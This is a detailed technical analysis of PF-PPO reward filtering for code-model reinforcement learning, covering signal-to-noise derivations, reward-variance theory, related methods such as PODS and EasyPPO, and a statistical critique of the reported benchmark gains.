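A wider spread can still be useful. In the constant-noise model, the response with the higher reward is the better one in 75% of randomly chosen pairs, but in about 92% of pairs made from the top and bottom of five responses, because their rewards are usually much further apart. BW therefore selects pairs that the reward model is more likely to rank correctly, even though the individual rewards are just as noisy. This reason for using extreme responses does not depend on the first premise.

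### The extreme-groups effect

Psychologists have long faced the same problem when they study only people with very high or very low scores. Preacher, Rucker and colleagues (2005), in *Use of the Extreme Groups Approach*, trace the practice to Alfred Binet, who in 1900 compared the five children judged most intelligent in a class of 32 with the six judged least intelligent. Selecting the extremes of a predictor usually increases its correlation with the outcome, and therefore R-squared. Preacher (2015), in *Extreme Groups Designs*, notes that the slope of the fitted line stays unbiased. In the constant-noise model, the slope is 1 for every filter.

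Some researchers justify deleting middle scores by arguing that they are less reliable, much as Zhang and Shen do for rewards. Preacher and colleagues reject comparisons of reliability before and after the deletion as evidence for this. In classical test theory, reliability is the share of variance in scores that comes from real differences between people. Deleting the middle scores increases the variance from real differences and leaves the error variance unchanged, so reliability rises whether or not the middle scores were less reliable.

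They illustrate this with a hypothetical 15-item questionnaire. Its reliability is 0.81 for the whole population, 0.42 for the middle half, and 0.35 for each of the outer quarters. When they combine the two outer quarters, reliability rises to 0.88. The combined extremes appear more reliable than the whole population, even though each extreme appears less reliable than the middle.

The point about spread applies to reward models because it depends only on how responses are selected. Preacher and colleagues also argue that psychological scores are usually most reliable in the middle of the range, because most questionnaires consist of items suited to average people. Reward models aren't built from such items, so this argument doesn't apply to them.

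Selecting extremes strengthens an existing correlation but does not create one. As *How to Enhance the Power to Detect Brain–Behavior Correlations With Limited Resources* (2018) points out, a true correlation of zero remains zero on average after such selection. The high values for BR and BW therefore show that rewards carry information about actual scores, as the unfiltered value of 0.886 already did.

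Preacher also notes that choosing extreme cases before measuring the outcome can make a study cheaper for the same statistical power, whereas discarding middle cases after collecting all the data reduces power. PF-PPO mixes the two approaches, since it discards responses after the policy has generated them and the reward model has scored them, but before the compute-intensive update.

### Correcting for the spread

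Preacher and colleagues note that a formula published by Karl Pearson in 1903 can correct a correlation for selection on the predictor. In terms of R-squared, with V the variance of the selected rewards relative to all rewards, it becomes

$$R^2_{\mathrm{corrected}} = \frac{R^2}{R^2 + V(1-R^2)}$$

The formula gives 0.50 for every filter under the constant-noise model, as it should. The last column below shows the result of applying it to Zhang and Shen's values for the supervised policy, with the same V. They did not make this correction.

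| Filter | V | R-squared with constant noise | Measured R-squared | Measured, after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.886 | 0.886 |
| BoN | 0.45 | 0.31 | 0.454 | 0.650 |
| BR | 1.11 | 0.53 | 0.922 | 0.914 |
| BW | 1.80 | 0.64 | 0.952 | 0.917 |

About half of BW's lead over no filter disappears, and BR and BW become almost equal. Both still lead by about 0.03, possibly because rewards really are more reliable at the extremes.

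The corrected values are rough because Zhang and Shen rank responses within each problem but calculate R-squared across problems. If half the variance in rewards came from differences between problems, BW would increase the total variance by only 40%, and its corrected value would be 0.934, leaving more of its lead unexplained.

The result also depends on how the responses are grouped. If every group holds the same number of responses, averaging reduces the noise equally in all groups, and the effect of the spread remains. But if each group covers an equal range of rewards, filtering also changes how many responses each group contains. BoN would leave the low-reward groups almost empty, so their averages would vary widely. That might explain why BoN's measured value fell much further than the model predicts.

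BoN's low R-squared of 0.454 is also a poor guide to whether its rewards are reliable in Zhang and Shen's sense, that responses with similar rewards perform consistently. If 95% of the selected programs passed at every reward BoN selects, performance would be highly consistent, but a line through the points would be flat and R-squared would be close to zero. The low value therefore does not show that the highest rewards are often wrong.

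### Two values for the same filter

The paper's two tables of R-squared values for the supervised policy give different values for BR. The first gives 0.922, and the second, which compares eleven training methods, gives 0.841. The value for no filter is 0.886, so BR looks better than no filter with the first value and worse with the second.

The second table lists 0.782 for PPO with one response per prompt and 0.886 for PPO-M with several. Neither method filters samples, and both start from the same policy and reward model, so the difference of 0.104 must have another cause, such as the number of responses in each group. In the constant-noise model, shrinking the groups to slightly less than half their size would produce a difference this large. The difference is larger than BW's lead of 0.066 over no filter, so comparisons between filters are meaningful only if the number of responses and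 the grouping are the same.

Zhang and Shen found that R-squared generally rose with benchmark scores, but they acknowledge that it is "not a perfect tool" and leave the search for a better one to future work. One alternative is the residual variance, the average squared distance of actual scores from the fitted line. It would stay at 1 for every filter in the constant-noise model, and it would fall if a filter selected responses with less noise.

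With pass/fail scores, though, the residual variance also depends on the pass rate, so it could not distinguish weak rewards from wrong ones. Distinguishing them would still require the calibration test on pairs of responses to the same problem.

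## What filtering does to signal, noise and the training objective

R-squared describes how well the selected rewards predict actual scores, but the policy learns from the update that PPO computes with those rewards. The third premise of the argument for filtering is that dropping unreliable rewards should raise this update's signal-to-noise ratio. Zhang and Shen did not measure the ratio; they infer this increase from the fact that most of their filters beat ordinary PPO. A small model of one group of responses is enough to calculate the ratio.

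### The ratio for one group of responses

The constant-noise model that explained the R-squared values also applies here. Each actual score is the reward plus an independent error with variance $\sigma^2$, $s = r + e$.

Suppose that the update pushes on each response in proportion to its reward. A push towards a response with a high actual score improves the policy, and a push towards one with a low actual score makes it worse. Reward times actual score therefore measures how much good each push does. Over the responses used, the total is

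$$\sum_i r_i s_i = \sum_i r_i^2 + \sum_i r_i e_i$$

The first sum is the useful part of the update and is never negative. The second comes from the errors. It averages zero, and its variance is $\sigma^2$ times the expected sum of squared rewards. Squaring the expected useful part and dividing by this variance gives

$$\mathrm{SNR} = \frac{\big(\mathbb{E}\sum_i r_i^2\big)^2}{\sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}\sum_i r_i^2} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\sum_i r_i^2}{\sigma^2}$$

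With an error variance of 1, the ratio equals the expected sum of squared rewards. Five random responses contribute 1 each, for a total of 5. The highest and lowest of the five contribute 1.80 each, so the middle three together contribute 1.40.

| Responses used, out of five | Average number used | Signal-to-noise ratio |
|---|---|---|
| All | 5 | 5.0 |
| Best and worst (BW) | 2 | 3.6 |
| Best, and each other one a quarter of the time (BR) | 2 | 2.6 |
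| Two at random | 2 | 2.0 |
| Best only (BoN) | 1 | 1.8 |

If the policy can train on only two responses per prompt, the best and the worst (BW) are much better than two random ones. But PPO-M trains on all five and has a higher signal-to-noise ratio than any filter. BW would need about 39% more prompts than PPO-M to get an equally clear update.

Filtering does badly here because PPO already gives less weight to responses with moderate rewards. A response with a reward of 0.1 gets a tenth of the weight of a response with a reward of 1, and its error adds a hundredth as much variance. Deleting that response removes very little noise, along with the little signal it carried.

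### How much noisier the middle has to be

The premise behind PF-PPO is that errors are larger in the middle. Let $v_e$ be the error variance of the highest- and lowest-ranked responses and $v_m$ that of the other three. The two ratios are then

$$\mathrm{SNR}_{\mathrm{all}} = \frac{5^2}{3.6\,v_e + 1.4\,v_m}, \qquad \mathrm{SNR}_{\mathrm{BW}} = \frac{3.6^2}{3.6\,v_e} = \frac{3.6}{v_e}$$

BW has the higher ratio when $3.6\,(3.6\,v_e + 1.4\,v_m) > 25\,v_e$, which simplifies to

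$$\frac{v_m}{v_e} > \frac{12.04}{5.04} \approx 2.4$$

So the error variance in the middle must be about 2.4 times that at the extremes before filtering beats using everything.

The figure assumes that rewards are normally distributed and that errors are independent and average zero at every reward. It also assumes that updating on one response doesn't affect the others, although in a real network similar programs share parameters. Finally, it measures rewards from the policy's true average. If the update subtracts the mean of the responses it uses, as GRPO does, the ratio becomes 4.0 for all five responses, 3.1 for the best and worst, and 1.0 for two random ones, and the threshold rises slightly to 2.5.

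With pass/fail scores, a threshold of 2.4 can be reached. The variance of a pass/fail result is 0.25 at a pass rate of 50% and falls by a factor of 2.4 at a pass rate of about 88% or 12%. If middle-ranked programs pass half the time, top-ranked programs more than 88% of the time and bottom-ranked ones less than 12%, filtering does about as well as not filtering, or better. This could happen even with a perfectly calibrated reward model.

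On an easy problem, the middle-ranked programs are much less likely to be noisier than the extremes. Suppose the pass rate is 95% for the top-ranked program, 80% for those in the middle and 50% for the lowest. The variances are 0.05, 0.16 and 0.25, so the middle is hardly noisier than the average of the two extremes, and BW keeps the noisiest response. On hard problems, the top-ranked response can be the noisy one. Ranking within each prompt makes this unavoidable, since the best of five bad programs may well be a doubtful case.

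The signal-to-noise ratio is highest when the update multiplies each sample's contribution by the inverse of its error variance, even when moderate rewards are noisy enough for deleting them to help. At the break-even point of 2.4, this weighting would reach a ratio of 4.2, compared with 3.6 for both BW and training on all five samples. A developer who knew the error variances would reduce the influence of moderate rewards without discarding them.

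### Errors outside the noise term

*On Training in Imagination* (2026), a study of reinforcement learning with learned models of both the environment and the reward, proves that reward errors with zero mean leave the expected policy gradient unchanged. It also examines how to split a fixed budget between a few careful reward annotations and many cheap ones. The variance that reward errors add to the gradient estimate is proportional to the error variance divided by the number of responses, so careful annotation is worthwhile only if it reduces the error variance by a larger factor than it raises the cost. Averaging two annotators' scores halves the error variance but doubles the cost, so it gains nothing. Filtering involves a similar tradeoff because it discards three in five responses in exchange for rewards that may be less noisy.

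Systematic errors do not fit into this trade, because they are part of the expected update and do not average out. This matters for how researchers measure the ratio. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports its inverse for the whole gradient $g$:

$$\frac{\mathrm{tr}\big(\mathrm{Cov}(g)\big)}{\lVert \mathbb{E}(g) \rVert^2}$$

The numerator is the sum of the variances of the gradient's components, and the denominator is the squared length of the average gradient. This ratio can look excellent when measured with a biased reward model, even if the average gradient moves the model towards writing buggy code. Detecting the problem requires a comparison with actual scores, as in the calculation above.

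### When saving on updates is worth the loss

Filtering also makes each update cheaper, and a developer can spend the saved time on more prompts. Let $g$ be the cost of generating and scoring one response and $u$ the cost of updating on it. Training on all five costs $5g + 5u$ per prompt, and BW costs $5g + 2u$. Ratios add up across independent prompts, so the fair comparison is the ratio per unit of cost:

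$$\frac{3.6}{5g + 2u} > \frac{5}{5g + 5u} \quad \text{when} \quad u > 0.875\,g$$

Under constant noise, BW is more efficient if updating on a response takes at least seven-eighths as long as generating it, which means that generation takes no more than about 53% of the time when training on all five responses.

Systems differ in whether generating responses or updating the model limits training. In *Not All Rollouts are Useful*, Xu, Savani and colleagues (2025) timed a 3-billion-parameter model on eight GPUs. Generating responses in larger batches cut the time per token by a factor of 21, while updates ran out of memory beyond 32 responses per GPU. In *Learning as Reasoning Unfolds*, however, Jiang, Liu and Mirzasoleiman (2026) found that generation took at least half of GRPO's training time for a 1.5-billion-parameter model, and they note that long reasoning makes the problem worse. When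 generation takes this much of the training time, a filter that needs many extra responses is inefficient.

With a larger group, filtering can retain the same share of the signal-to-noise ratio with fewer updates. Keeping the best and worst of five samples retains 72% of the unfiltered ratio with 40% of the updates. In a very large group, keeping the quarter of samples with the most extreme rewards also retains 72%, with only 25% of the updates. In both cases the benefit comes from the size of the rewards and doesn't require the errors to differ between samples.

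### Why reward spread affects learning

PF-PPO may work for a reason other than filtering out unreliable rewards. Choosing the top and bottom responses widens the spread of rewards, which may help even if moderate rewards are reliable.

The theory most often used to support this idea is Razin and colleagues' result that low reward variance slows learning. When the policy's likely responses all have nearly the same reward, moving probability from one to another barely changes the average reward, so the objective is almost flat and its gradient is small. They also proved that the gradient does not grow quickly once training begins, because the higher derivatives of the objective are small as well.

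The same reasoning shows how a more accurate reward model can be worse for training. Progress can be arbitrarily slow with a reward model that ranks every response correctly but gives almost equal rewards to those the policy is likely to write. Training can be faster with a reward model that ranks nearly everything wrongly but gives one good response a far higher reward than the rest, because the policy then learns to produce that response in a time inversely proportional to its initial probability.

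Razin and colleagues tested this by training Pythia-2.8B, a small language model, with several reward models. They used ArmoRM, a strong existing reward model, as the "true" reward in place of human judgement. They also built a version of ArmoRM that kept every ranking but reduced the gaps between scores.

| Reward used in training | Variance of rewards | Accuracy on the policy's own responses |
|---|---|---|
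| Trained on comparisons of the policy's own responses | 0.630 | 66.0% |
| Trained on comparisons from other sources | 0.314 | 58.7% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% |
| True reward, squeezed | 0.111 | 100% |

The squeezed reward raised the true reward significantly more slowly than less accurate reward models did. For the first couple of passes over the data, training with a learned reward model worked better than training with the true reward. After one pass, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with the reward model's variance and −0.28 with its accuracy on the policy's own responses. The average of variance and accuracy had a correlation of 0.94 with the gain.

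These correlations come from only a few reward models, one of which Razin and colleagues designed to be accurate and slow. The advantage of high variance also faded with longer training. The true reward levelled off sooner under learned reward models and could fall. In a second experiment, the publicly available reward model with the highest variance produced the largest gain in its own reward, but it was inaccurate and did not produce the largest gain in true reward.

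The theory supports filtering only indirectly. It concerns variance across all the responses a policy might write, which a filter does not change. Deleting the middle of each group therefore leaves the objective for the original policy as flat as before. The theory also assumes that the exact gradient is known, so it does not address sampling noise. A filter can increase the average contribution of each response to the update, much as a higher learning rate would, but Zhang and Shen normalise rewards and advantages, which removes much of that effect. The contrast within a group remains. A wide gap between two rewards is large compared with the errors in them, so the update more often favours the better response.

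### The max-variance rule

Xu and colleagues' method, policy optimisation with down-sampling (PODS), generates $n$ responses to a prompt and trains on the subset of $m$ whose rewards have the highest variance. Trying every subset would take far too long, but they proved that the best one always consists of some of the highest-reward responses and some of the lowest.

The proof swaps one response at a time. Suppose a subset contains a reward $r$ below its mean $\mu$ but leaves out a lower reward $r'$. Replacing $r$ with $r'$ changes the mean to $\mu'$ and the variance by

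$$\frac{1}{m}\,(r' - r)\,\big((r' + r) - (\mu' + \mu)\big)$$

The first bracket is zero or negative because $r'$ is no higher than $r$. The second is too, because $r$ is no higher than the old mean and $r'$ is no higher than the new one. Their product is therefore never negative, so the swap never lowers the variance. Swapping a reward above the mean for a higher one never lowers it either. Repeating such swaps removes the rewards in the middle of the range.

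An algorithm then only has to sort the rewards and compare the $m + 1$ ways of dividing the subset between top and bottom. The best division can be unequal. For example, with rewards of 1.0, 0.9, 0.9, 0.8 and 0, the best subset of three has two from the top and one from the bottom. With pass/fail rewards and an even $m$, taking half from each end is always optimal. The best subset of two is the highest and lowest rewards, so BW's choice of responses also follows from maximising variance, with no assumption about which rewards are reliable.

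Xu and colleagues compared four rules for selecting training responses, using Qwen2.5-3B and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. For each prompt, they kept 16 of 64 responses: the set whose rewards varied most, those with the highest rewards, a random set, or a set spaced evenly through the reward distribution. The max-variance rule gave the highest test accuracy throughout training. They attribute the weakness of keeping only the highest-reward responses to the lack of negative feedback.

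Across six combinations of model, task and hardware, covering school mathematics, competition mathematics and chemistry questions, GRPO with PODS reached 99% of ordinary GRPO's peak accuracy 1.7 to 3.0 times faster. The four single-GPU tests gave PODS an advantage, since it chose from 32 or 64 responses per prompt while the baseline generated 8 or 16. In the two multi-GPU tests, both methods generated 512 responses per prompt, and PODS trained on 128 of them. It was 1.7 times faster in both tests. This setup resembles the comparison between PF-PPO and PPO-M, but the speedup is in wall-clock time, so at least some of the gain comes from updates that need less compute.

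PODS also worked better when it calculated the mean and standard deviation of the rewards from only the selected responses, rather than from all the generated ones. Suppose one response in eight is correct, and the filter keeps it and one wrong response. With the full group's mean of 0.125, the differences from the mean are +0.875 and −0.125, so the update mostly encourages the correct response. With the selected pair's mean of 0.5, the differences are +0.5 and −0.5, so the update discourages the wrong response as strongly as it encourages the correct one.

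The ranking of the four rules may also depend on the training setup, since Xu and colleagues compared them in only one setting. *Thompson-Sampled Curriculum for GRPO* (2026) found that, for methods that select prompts, the learning rate and the balance between prompts and responses in each step can change which method looks better.

### Reliability or spread?

The rewards in PODS came from rules that checked the answer and its format, so there were no unreliable moderate rewards to remove. Any gain from keeping the extremes must have had another source. Zhang and Shen also saw a gain from filtering when they replaced their reward model with an answer check. PF-PPO beat ordinary PPO (PPO-S) by 1.7 and 0.4 points on their two mathematics benchmarks, but that gain could have come from using several responses per prompt.

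Zhang and Shen's results with BoN also fit the spread explanation better. Training on only the top response did worse than no filter in their experiments, though it should work well if high rewards are the most reliable. They explain this by the need for bad examples to contrast with good ones, which is an argument about spread.

Selecting whole prompts also works when rewards are reliable. In *RAGEN-2*, Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026) sorted prompts by the variance of their rewards and measured the gradients. The gradient from rewards grew steadily with the variance, while the gradient from the KL penalty and a bonus for varied output stayed the same and so dominated the update on low-variance prompts. Policies trained on many such prompts drifted towards stock reasoning that looked varied but hardly depended on the question. Training only on high-variance prompts reduced this drift and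 improved performance. Noise here means random variation between samples plus the gradient from the penalty and bonus, and reward errors play no special part.

Jiang and colleagues proved that, with pass/fail rewards and no KL penalty, the standard deviation of a group's rewards sets an upper limit on the size of GRPO's gradient. Their method generates a few responses to every prompt, then generates more for the prompts with the highest variance and keeps all the responses. It needed up to 2.3 times fewer responses to reach a given accuracy in mathematics, and 1.49 times fewer to match GRPO's final result in code. With a similar aim, *Prune as You Generate* (2026) scores unfinished responses and prunes them towards an equal number of right and wrong answers, which maximises the variance.

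Dropping groups whose rewards are nearly equal is useful because the differences carry almost no information. These prompt filters do this, but BW keeps a best and a worst response from every group.

Unreliable moderate rewards could still be a second cause. PF-PPO did better than PPO-M with the same number of generated responses, which the constant-noise model does not predict, so the error variance in the middle may have been more than 2.4 times that at the extremes. A direct test would hold the spread fixed by training one policy on pairs with rewards such as 0.9 and 0.5, and another on pairs with rewards such as 0.2 and −0.2, so that the gap is 0.4 in both. The first policy should improve faster if reliability matters, but the two should improve at about the same rate if only spread matters.

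### How filtering changes what the policy optimises

Selecting responses can also change the training objective. A clear example involves responses cut off at a length limit, which developers often exclude from training because the reward for an unfinished answer is noisy. *EasyPPO* (Zhou, Mang and colleagues, 2026) works out what happens when PPO excludes these responses from both the policy update and the critic update.

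Let $C$ stand for the responses that finish. A critic trained only on these learns to predict $V_C = \mathbb{E}(r \mid C)$, the average reward of finished responses. For a single prompt, that average is

$$\mathbb{E}(r \mid C) = \frac{\sum_{y \in C} \pi_\theta(y)\, r(y)}{P_\theta(C)}$$

where $P_\theta(C)$ is the probability of finishing. Differentiating the fraction gives one term for the change in the numerator and another for the change in the probability of finishing. The second term is exactly what subtracting $V_C$ from each reward contributes, so the two combine into

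$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}(r \mid C) = \mathbb{E}\big((r - V_C)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y) \mid C\big)$$

The right-hand side is the average update when PPO filters the training samples for both networks. Training therefore maximises the reward of finished responses but does not directly encourage the policy to finish its responses.

For example, suppose a policy finishes half of its responses, the finished ones have an average reward of 0.6, and unfinished ones get zero. If the policy switches to much longer reasoning and finishes only 10% of its responses, with an average reward of 0.9, the filtered objective rises from 0.6 to 0.9 while the overall average falls from 0.30 to 0.09.

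Zhou and colleagues observed this in training. They trained Qwen3.5-9B on difficult programming problems with a limit of 32,768 tokens. With both networks filtered, the reward of finished responses rose, but the share of unfinished ones approached 100%. With no filter, the reward collapsed repeatedly. The best of the three options was to filter only the policy's update and train the critic on everything. The critic then predicts the overall average, $V$, and the expected update becomes

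$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}(r \mid C) + (V_C - V)\,\nabla_\theta \log P_\theta(C)$$

The extra term pushes the policy towards finishing whenever finished responses earn more than average. In the example, $V_C - V$ starts at 0.3.

### What this means for PF-PPO

PF-PPO trains both the policy and the critic on the filtered responses, so the critic learns the average reward of those responses, which can differ from the average for all responses the policy generates.

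The worst failure in Zhou and colleagues' experiment should not occur with a filter based on rank. Every group has a best and a worst response, so a policy cannot make nearly all its responses rank in the middle, as it can make nearly all of them too long. Reward thresholds do not prevent the failure, because if PPO excludes every response that scores between two thresholds from both the policy and value updates, the policy can drift towards such responses without either network being trained on them.

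When filtering uses ranks, the shifted baseline causes the damage. Suppose that on an easy prompt, 80% of responses have a reward of 1, 10% have 0.8 and 10% have 0, for a true average of 0.88. Under BW, the highest of five responses almost always has a reward of 1 and the lowest averages 0.54, so the critic learns to predict about 0.77. In about a quarter of groups, the lowest reward is 0.8. BW can select that response as the bad example, but its advantage is 0.8 − 0.77 = +0.03, so the update makes it more likely. A critic trained on all responses would give it an advantage of −0.08.

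The opposite problem arises on hard prompts, where most rewards are low. The critic then predicts too high a reward, and BW can discourage the best of five responses. The baseline stays correct when rewards are spread evenly around their average, as in the constant-noise model.

Best-of-N (BoN) filtering distorts PPO's advantage estimates the most. If rewards follow a standard normal distribution, a critic trained on the best of five responses learns to predict 1.16. A response with a reward of 0.9 is well above the policy's average and may be the best in its group, but its advantage is −0.26. About half of the selected responses would have a negative advantage, so PPO would make them less likely. Supervised training on the best responses makes all of them more likely, which may be why it works much better than using BoN inside PPO.

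PPO's critic also makes a prediction at every token, and the effect of filtering on those predictions is harder to work out. At each point in a half-written program, a filtered critic learns the average reward of only the continuations that ranked first or last in their group. Zhou and colleagues note that their formula for whole responses need not hold at the token level. They also show that leaving responses out of the policy's update changes the average update by at most $2\Gamma P$, where $P$ is the share left out and $\Gamma$ is the largest possible contribution from one response. This limit is small if only unfinished responses are left out and they are rare. PF-PPO always leaves out 60%, which makes the limit $1.2\Gamma$, larger than the biggest possible update.

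Training the critic on all five responses would restore the correct baseline but lose the computation that filtering saves on the critic. It may also not be enough for good results. In Zhou and colleagues' tests, filtering only the policy's update raised the best score from 12.9 to 13.9 in programming and from 39.5 to 41.7 in search, but lowered it from 64.1 to 60.7 on competition mathematics. Two of three repeated runs in programming collapsed. Their full method, EasyPPO, also reduces the critic's exposure to prompts with highly variable rewards by lowering their influence on its updates, which they would otherwise dominate. BW raises the variance of the critic's rewards from 1 to 1.8 in the constant-noise model.

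### Correcting for the selection

A filter can preserve the original objective by giving more weight to the kinds of response it tends to drop. Zhu, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Dynamic Pruning for Efficient Group-Based Policy Optimization*, do this for GRPO. Their method looks for responses whose advantage is smaller in size than the group's average and drops each with a fixed probability. If a response had probability $P$ of being dropped and a share $C$ of the group survives, the method multiplies its contribution by

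$$\gamma = \frac{C}{1 - P}$$

In the example with four Python functions, the advantages are +0.7, +0.4, −0.3 and −0.8, and their average size is 0.55. The advantages of the buggy plain sort (+0.4) and the working two loops (−0.3) are smaller than that in size. If each of these two responses has a 50% chance of being dropped, three of the four responses survive on average, so $C$ is 0.75. A surviving middle response gets a weight of 1.5, and the other two responses get 0.75. Each middle response is kept half the time but has twice the relative weight when kept, so its average influence is the same as before.

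When Zhu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on competition mathematics, the method was 2.37 times faster than GRPO, and the resulting model scored 3.36% higher on average across six benchmarks. The method also skipped some prompts and packed responses more tightly into memory, so selecting responses explains only part of the speed-up.

Such a correction would cancel the filter's effect in PF-PPO, and it would make the updates from moderate rewards more variable by concentrating them in fewer responses. Developers also cannot apply it to BW by rank, because BW never selects the second, third or fourth response, and weighting cannot restore a response that has no chance of selection. If moderate rewards are wrong in a consistent direction, a filter helps by changing the objective.

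## What the experiments found

The fourth premise of the argument for filtering is that a cleaner training signal yields a better policy. Testing this requires training policies with and without a filter and comparing their actual scores. Zhang and colleagues describe their work as mostly empirical and leave deeper theory to future work, so the case for PF-PPO depends mainly on these tests.

### Training a code model

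The main tests used a 6.7-billion-parameter code model from DeepSeek. For HumanEval and MBPP, Zhang and Shen fine-tuned it on about 130,000 examples and then ran reinforcement learning on 3,000 prompts. For LeetCode, they trained on 1,000 problems from the site and tested on 160 contest problems, each with 100 test cases.

Every run made five passes over the 3,000 prompts. In each pass, PPO-M and PF-PPO each generated and scored 15,000 responses. PPO-M trained on all of them, and PF-PPO trained on about 6,000, so PF-PPO did about two-fifths as much gradient computation as PPO-M.

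PPO-S also trained on 15,000 responses per pass. It went through each prompt five times, generating one response each time, so responses to the same prompt usually ended up in different batches.

The table shows the percentage of problems that each policy solved with a single answer, choosing the most probable token at every step.

| Method | What it trains on | HumanEval | MBPP | LeetCode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
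| Supervised fine-tuning | Example answers | 74.2 | 70.8 | 15.2 |
| RAFT | The top response, by supervised learning | 76.9 | 71.3 | 17.8 |
| DPO | Comparisons, with no separate reward model | 78.4 | 73.7 | 23.0 |
| BOND | Best-of-N responses, in four rounds | 80.8 | 75.2 | 30.0 |
| PPO-S | All responses, one per prompt at a time | 78.1 | 73.8 | 25.2 |
| PPO-M | All five responses together | 80.2 | 75.0 | 29.8 |
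| PF-PPO (BoN) | The top response | 75.8 | 71.7 | 16.8 |
| PF-PPO (BR) | The top response and random others | 82.9 | 75.9 | 33.0 |
| PF-PPO (BW) | The top and bottom responses | 82.4 | 76.2 | 30.4 |

Either BR or BW scored highest on every benchmark. On LeetCode, BR beat PPO-S by 7.8 points. PPO-M, which has no filter, beat PPO-S by 4.6 points, and filtering added the other 3.2. On HumanEval, PPO-M gained 2.1 points over PPO-S, and filtering added another 2.7.

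PPO-M's gain is surprising because it used as many responses and as much computation as PPO-S. Zhang and Shen suggest that training on several responses to one prompt in the same or neighbouring batches gives the policy more detailed guidance. If so, rearranging the batches helped more on LeetCode than filtering did. Alternatively, the gain may be noise, if LeetCode scores vary by several points from run to run.

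BOND, the strongest method outside reinforcement learning, did about as well as PPO-M. It trains the policy towards the responses that best-of-N selection would produce. PF-PPO with BoN also learns from the top responses, but it scored only 0.9 to 1.6 points above the fine-tuned model it started from. Zhang and Shen attribute this small gain to the lack of bad examples.

PPO's shifted baseline could also explain BoN's result. In these runs, the critic's learning rate was a hundredth of the policy's, so the critic probably adapted slowly. But Zhang and Shen also normalised the advantages. This usually means subtracting the batch average, and that alone would give many of the top responses negative advantages.

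### The gains in the abstract

The abstract of the 2025 paper gives PF-PPO's gains as 7.9% on HumanEval, 0.7% on MBPP and 10.0% on LeetCode. These are relative gains, not percentage points. The first two match a comparison with Magicoder, another model of about seven billion parameters, which scored 76.8 on HumanEval and 75.7 on MBPP, while the third matches a comparison with BOND.

| Benchmark | Gain in the abstract | Baseline that fits | Gain in points | Gain over PPO-M in points |
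|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 7.9% | Magicoder | 6.1 | 2.7 |
| MBPP | 0.7% | Magicoder | 0.5 | 1.2 |
| LeetCode | 10.0% | BOND | 3.0 | 3.2 |

Each row uses the better of BR and BW, which is BW for MBPP and BR for the other two. The comparison with Magicoder is weak evidence about the effect of filtering, because Magicoder used different training data and no reinforcement learning, and its scores were reported by its developers. PPO-M is the right baseline for the filter, since it used the same prompts, reward model and number of responses.

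### How much could be chance

The benchmarks are small. The standard error is about 3 points for a score near 80% on HumanEval (164 problems), 3.6 points for a score near 30% on LeetCode (160 problems), and 2.2 points for MBPP (378 problems).

Testing BR and PPO-M on the same problems makes the comparison a little more precise. If their results differed on one problem in ten, the standard error of the difference in scores would be about 2.5 points on HumanEval and LeetCode and 1.6 on MBPP. BR's leads of 2.7, 3.2 and 0.9 points on the three benchmarks would then be about one standard error or less. Over all 702 problems, BR solved about 13 more than PPO-M, with a standard error of about 8 under the same assumption.

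These calculations assume one evaluation of one policy. A HumanEval score of 80.2% would mean 131.5 solved problems, so some of the scores may be averages over several evaluations or runs. Averaging would reduce the noise from training and sampling, but not the error from having so few problems.

Reporting the best checkpoint biases the scores upward. For each benchmark and method, Zhang and Shen report the best score from the five passes, so the HumanEval and MBPP scores may come from different checkpoints of the same run. If five checkpoints are equally good and their scores vary with a standard deviation of 1 point, the best score will be about 1.2 points too high on average. Much of this bias cancels when methods are compared, because it affects all of them. But a method whose scores vary twice as much has twice the bias, and the extra 1.2 points would look like a real gain.

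Zhang and Shen also report two different HumanEval scores for PPO-M, 80.2 in the main comparison and 80.8 in the comparison of eleven strategies. With the higher figure, BR's lead shrinks from 2.7 points to 2.1.

BR and BW both beat PPO-M on all three benchmarks, and five other filters beat it on HumanEval, which supports PF-PPO. But these results are not independent because they all share one baseline. A single unlucky PPO-M run would make all seven filters look good on HumanEval.

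None of the eleven strategies trains on two responses chosen at random from five. Such a control would make as few gradient updates as PF-PPO without favouring extreme rewards. If it also beat PPO-M, the benefit would come from making fewer updates rather than from choosing better responses.

### Does R-squared predict the best filter?

To test their advice on choosing a filter by R-squared, Zhang and Shen trained a policy with each of eleven strategies.

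| Strategy | R-squared before training | HumanEval after training |
|---|---|---|
| PF-PPO (BW) | 0.952 | 82.4 |
| PPO-pow-3 | 0.946 | 81.9 |
| PPO-pow-2 | 0.939 | 81.3 |
| PPO-top-bottom | 0.927 | 81.7 |
| PPO-pow-1 | 0.926 | 81.0 |
| PPO-top-random | 0.889 | 81.9 |
| PPO-M | 0.886 | 80.8 |
| PF-PPO (BR) | 0.841 | 82.9 |
| PPO-S | 0.782 | 78.1 |
| PPO-top | 0.621 | 80.5 |
| PF-PPO (BoN) | 0.454 | 75.8 |

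The correlation between the two columns is 0.80, but it falls to 0.47 without BoN, which has by far the lowest values in both. Among the eight strategies with an R-squared above 0.8, the correlation is −0.28. It becomes +0.35 if BR's 0.841 is replaced with the 0.922 that another table gives for the same filter. R-squared therefore identified one very bad filter, but it has not been shown to distinguish between reasonable ones.

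The HumanEval scores of the eight strategies span only 2.1 points, or three to four problems, so the strategies would be hard to rank with any measure. Choosing the strategy with the highest R-squared did give a good result, since that strategy, BW, has the second-highest score. Zhang and Shen also observe that the two rank-based filters beat those based on thresholds or powers, but BW leads the best of the latter by only 0.5 points, less than one problem.

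PPO-top's result is hard to reconcile with the view that training needs bad examples. Like BoN, it leaves out the responses with the lowest rewards, yet it scored 80.5, almost the same as PPO-M and 4.7 points above BoN. Because it filters by a reward threshold rather than by rank, it can keep several responses to one prompt, and a fairly low threshold would leave enough variation in the rewards for the policy to learn from.

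### Equal rewards, better code

The training curves on HumanEval support the argument for filtering better than the final scores alone do. PF-PPO and PPO-M reached similar rewards on the policy's unfiltered responses, but PF-PPO's responses passed the tests more often. Zhang and Shen conclude that PF-PPO reduces reward over-optimisation because it learns from responses that the reward model scores reliably.

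The number of updates could also matter. PPO-M made two and a half times as many as PF-PPO, which gave it more opportunity to learn the reward model's mistakes. Choosing the best of five checkpoints protects PPO-M against some of this damage, since an earlier checkpoint can be used if performance declines late in training. If the control with two random responses reached the same reward as PF-PPO but passed fewer tests, the choice of responses would be a more likely cause than the number of updates.

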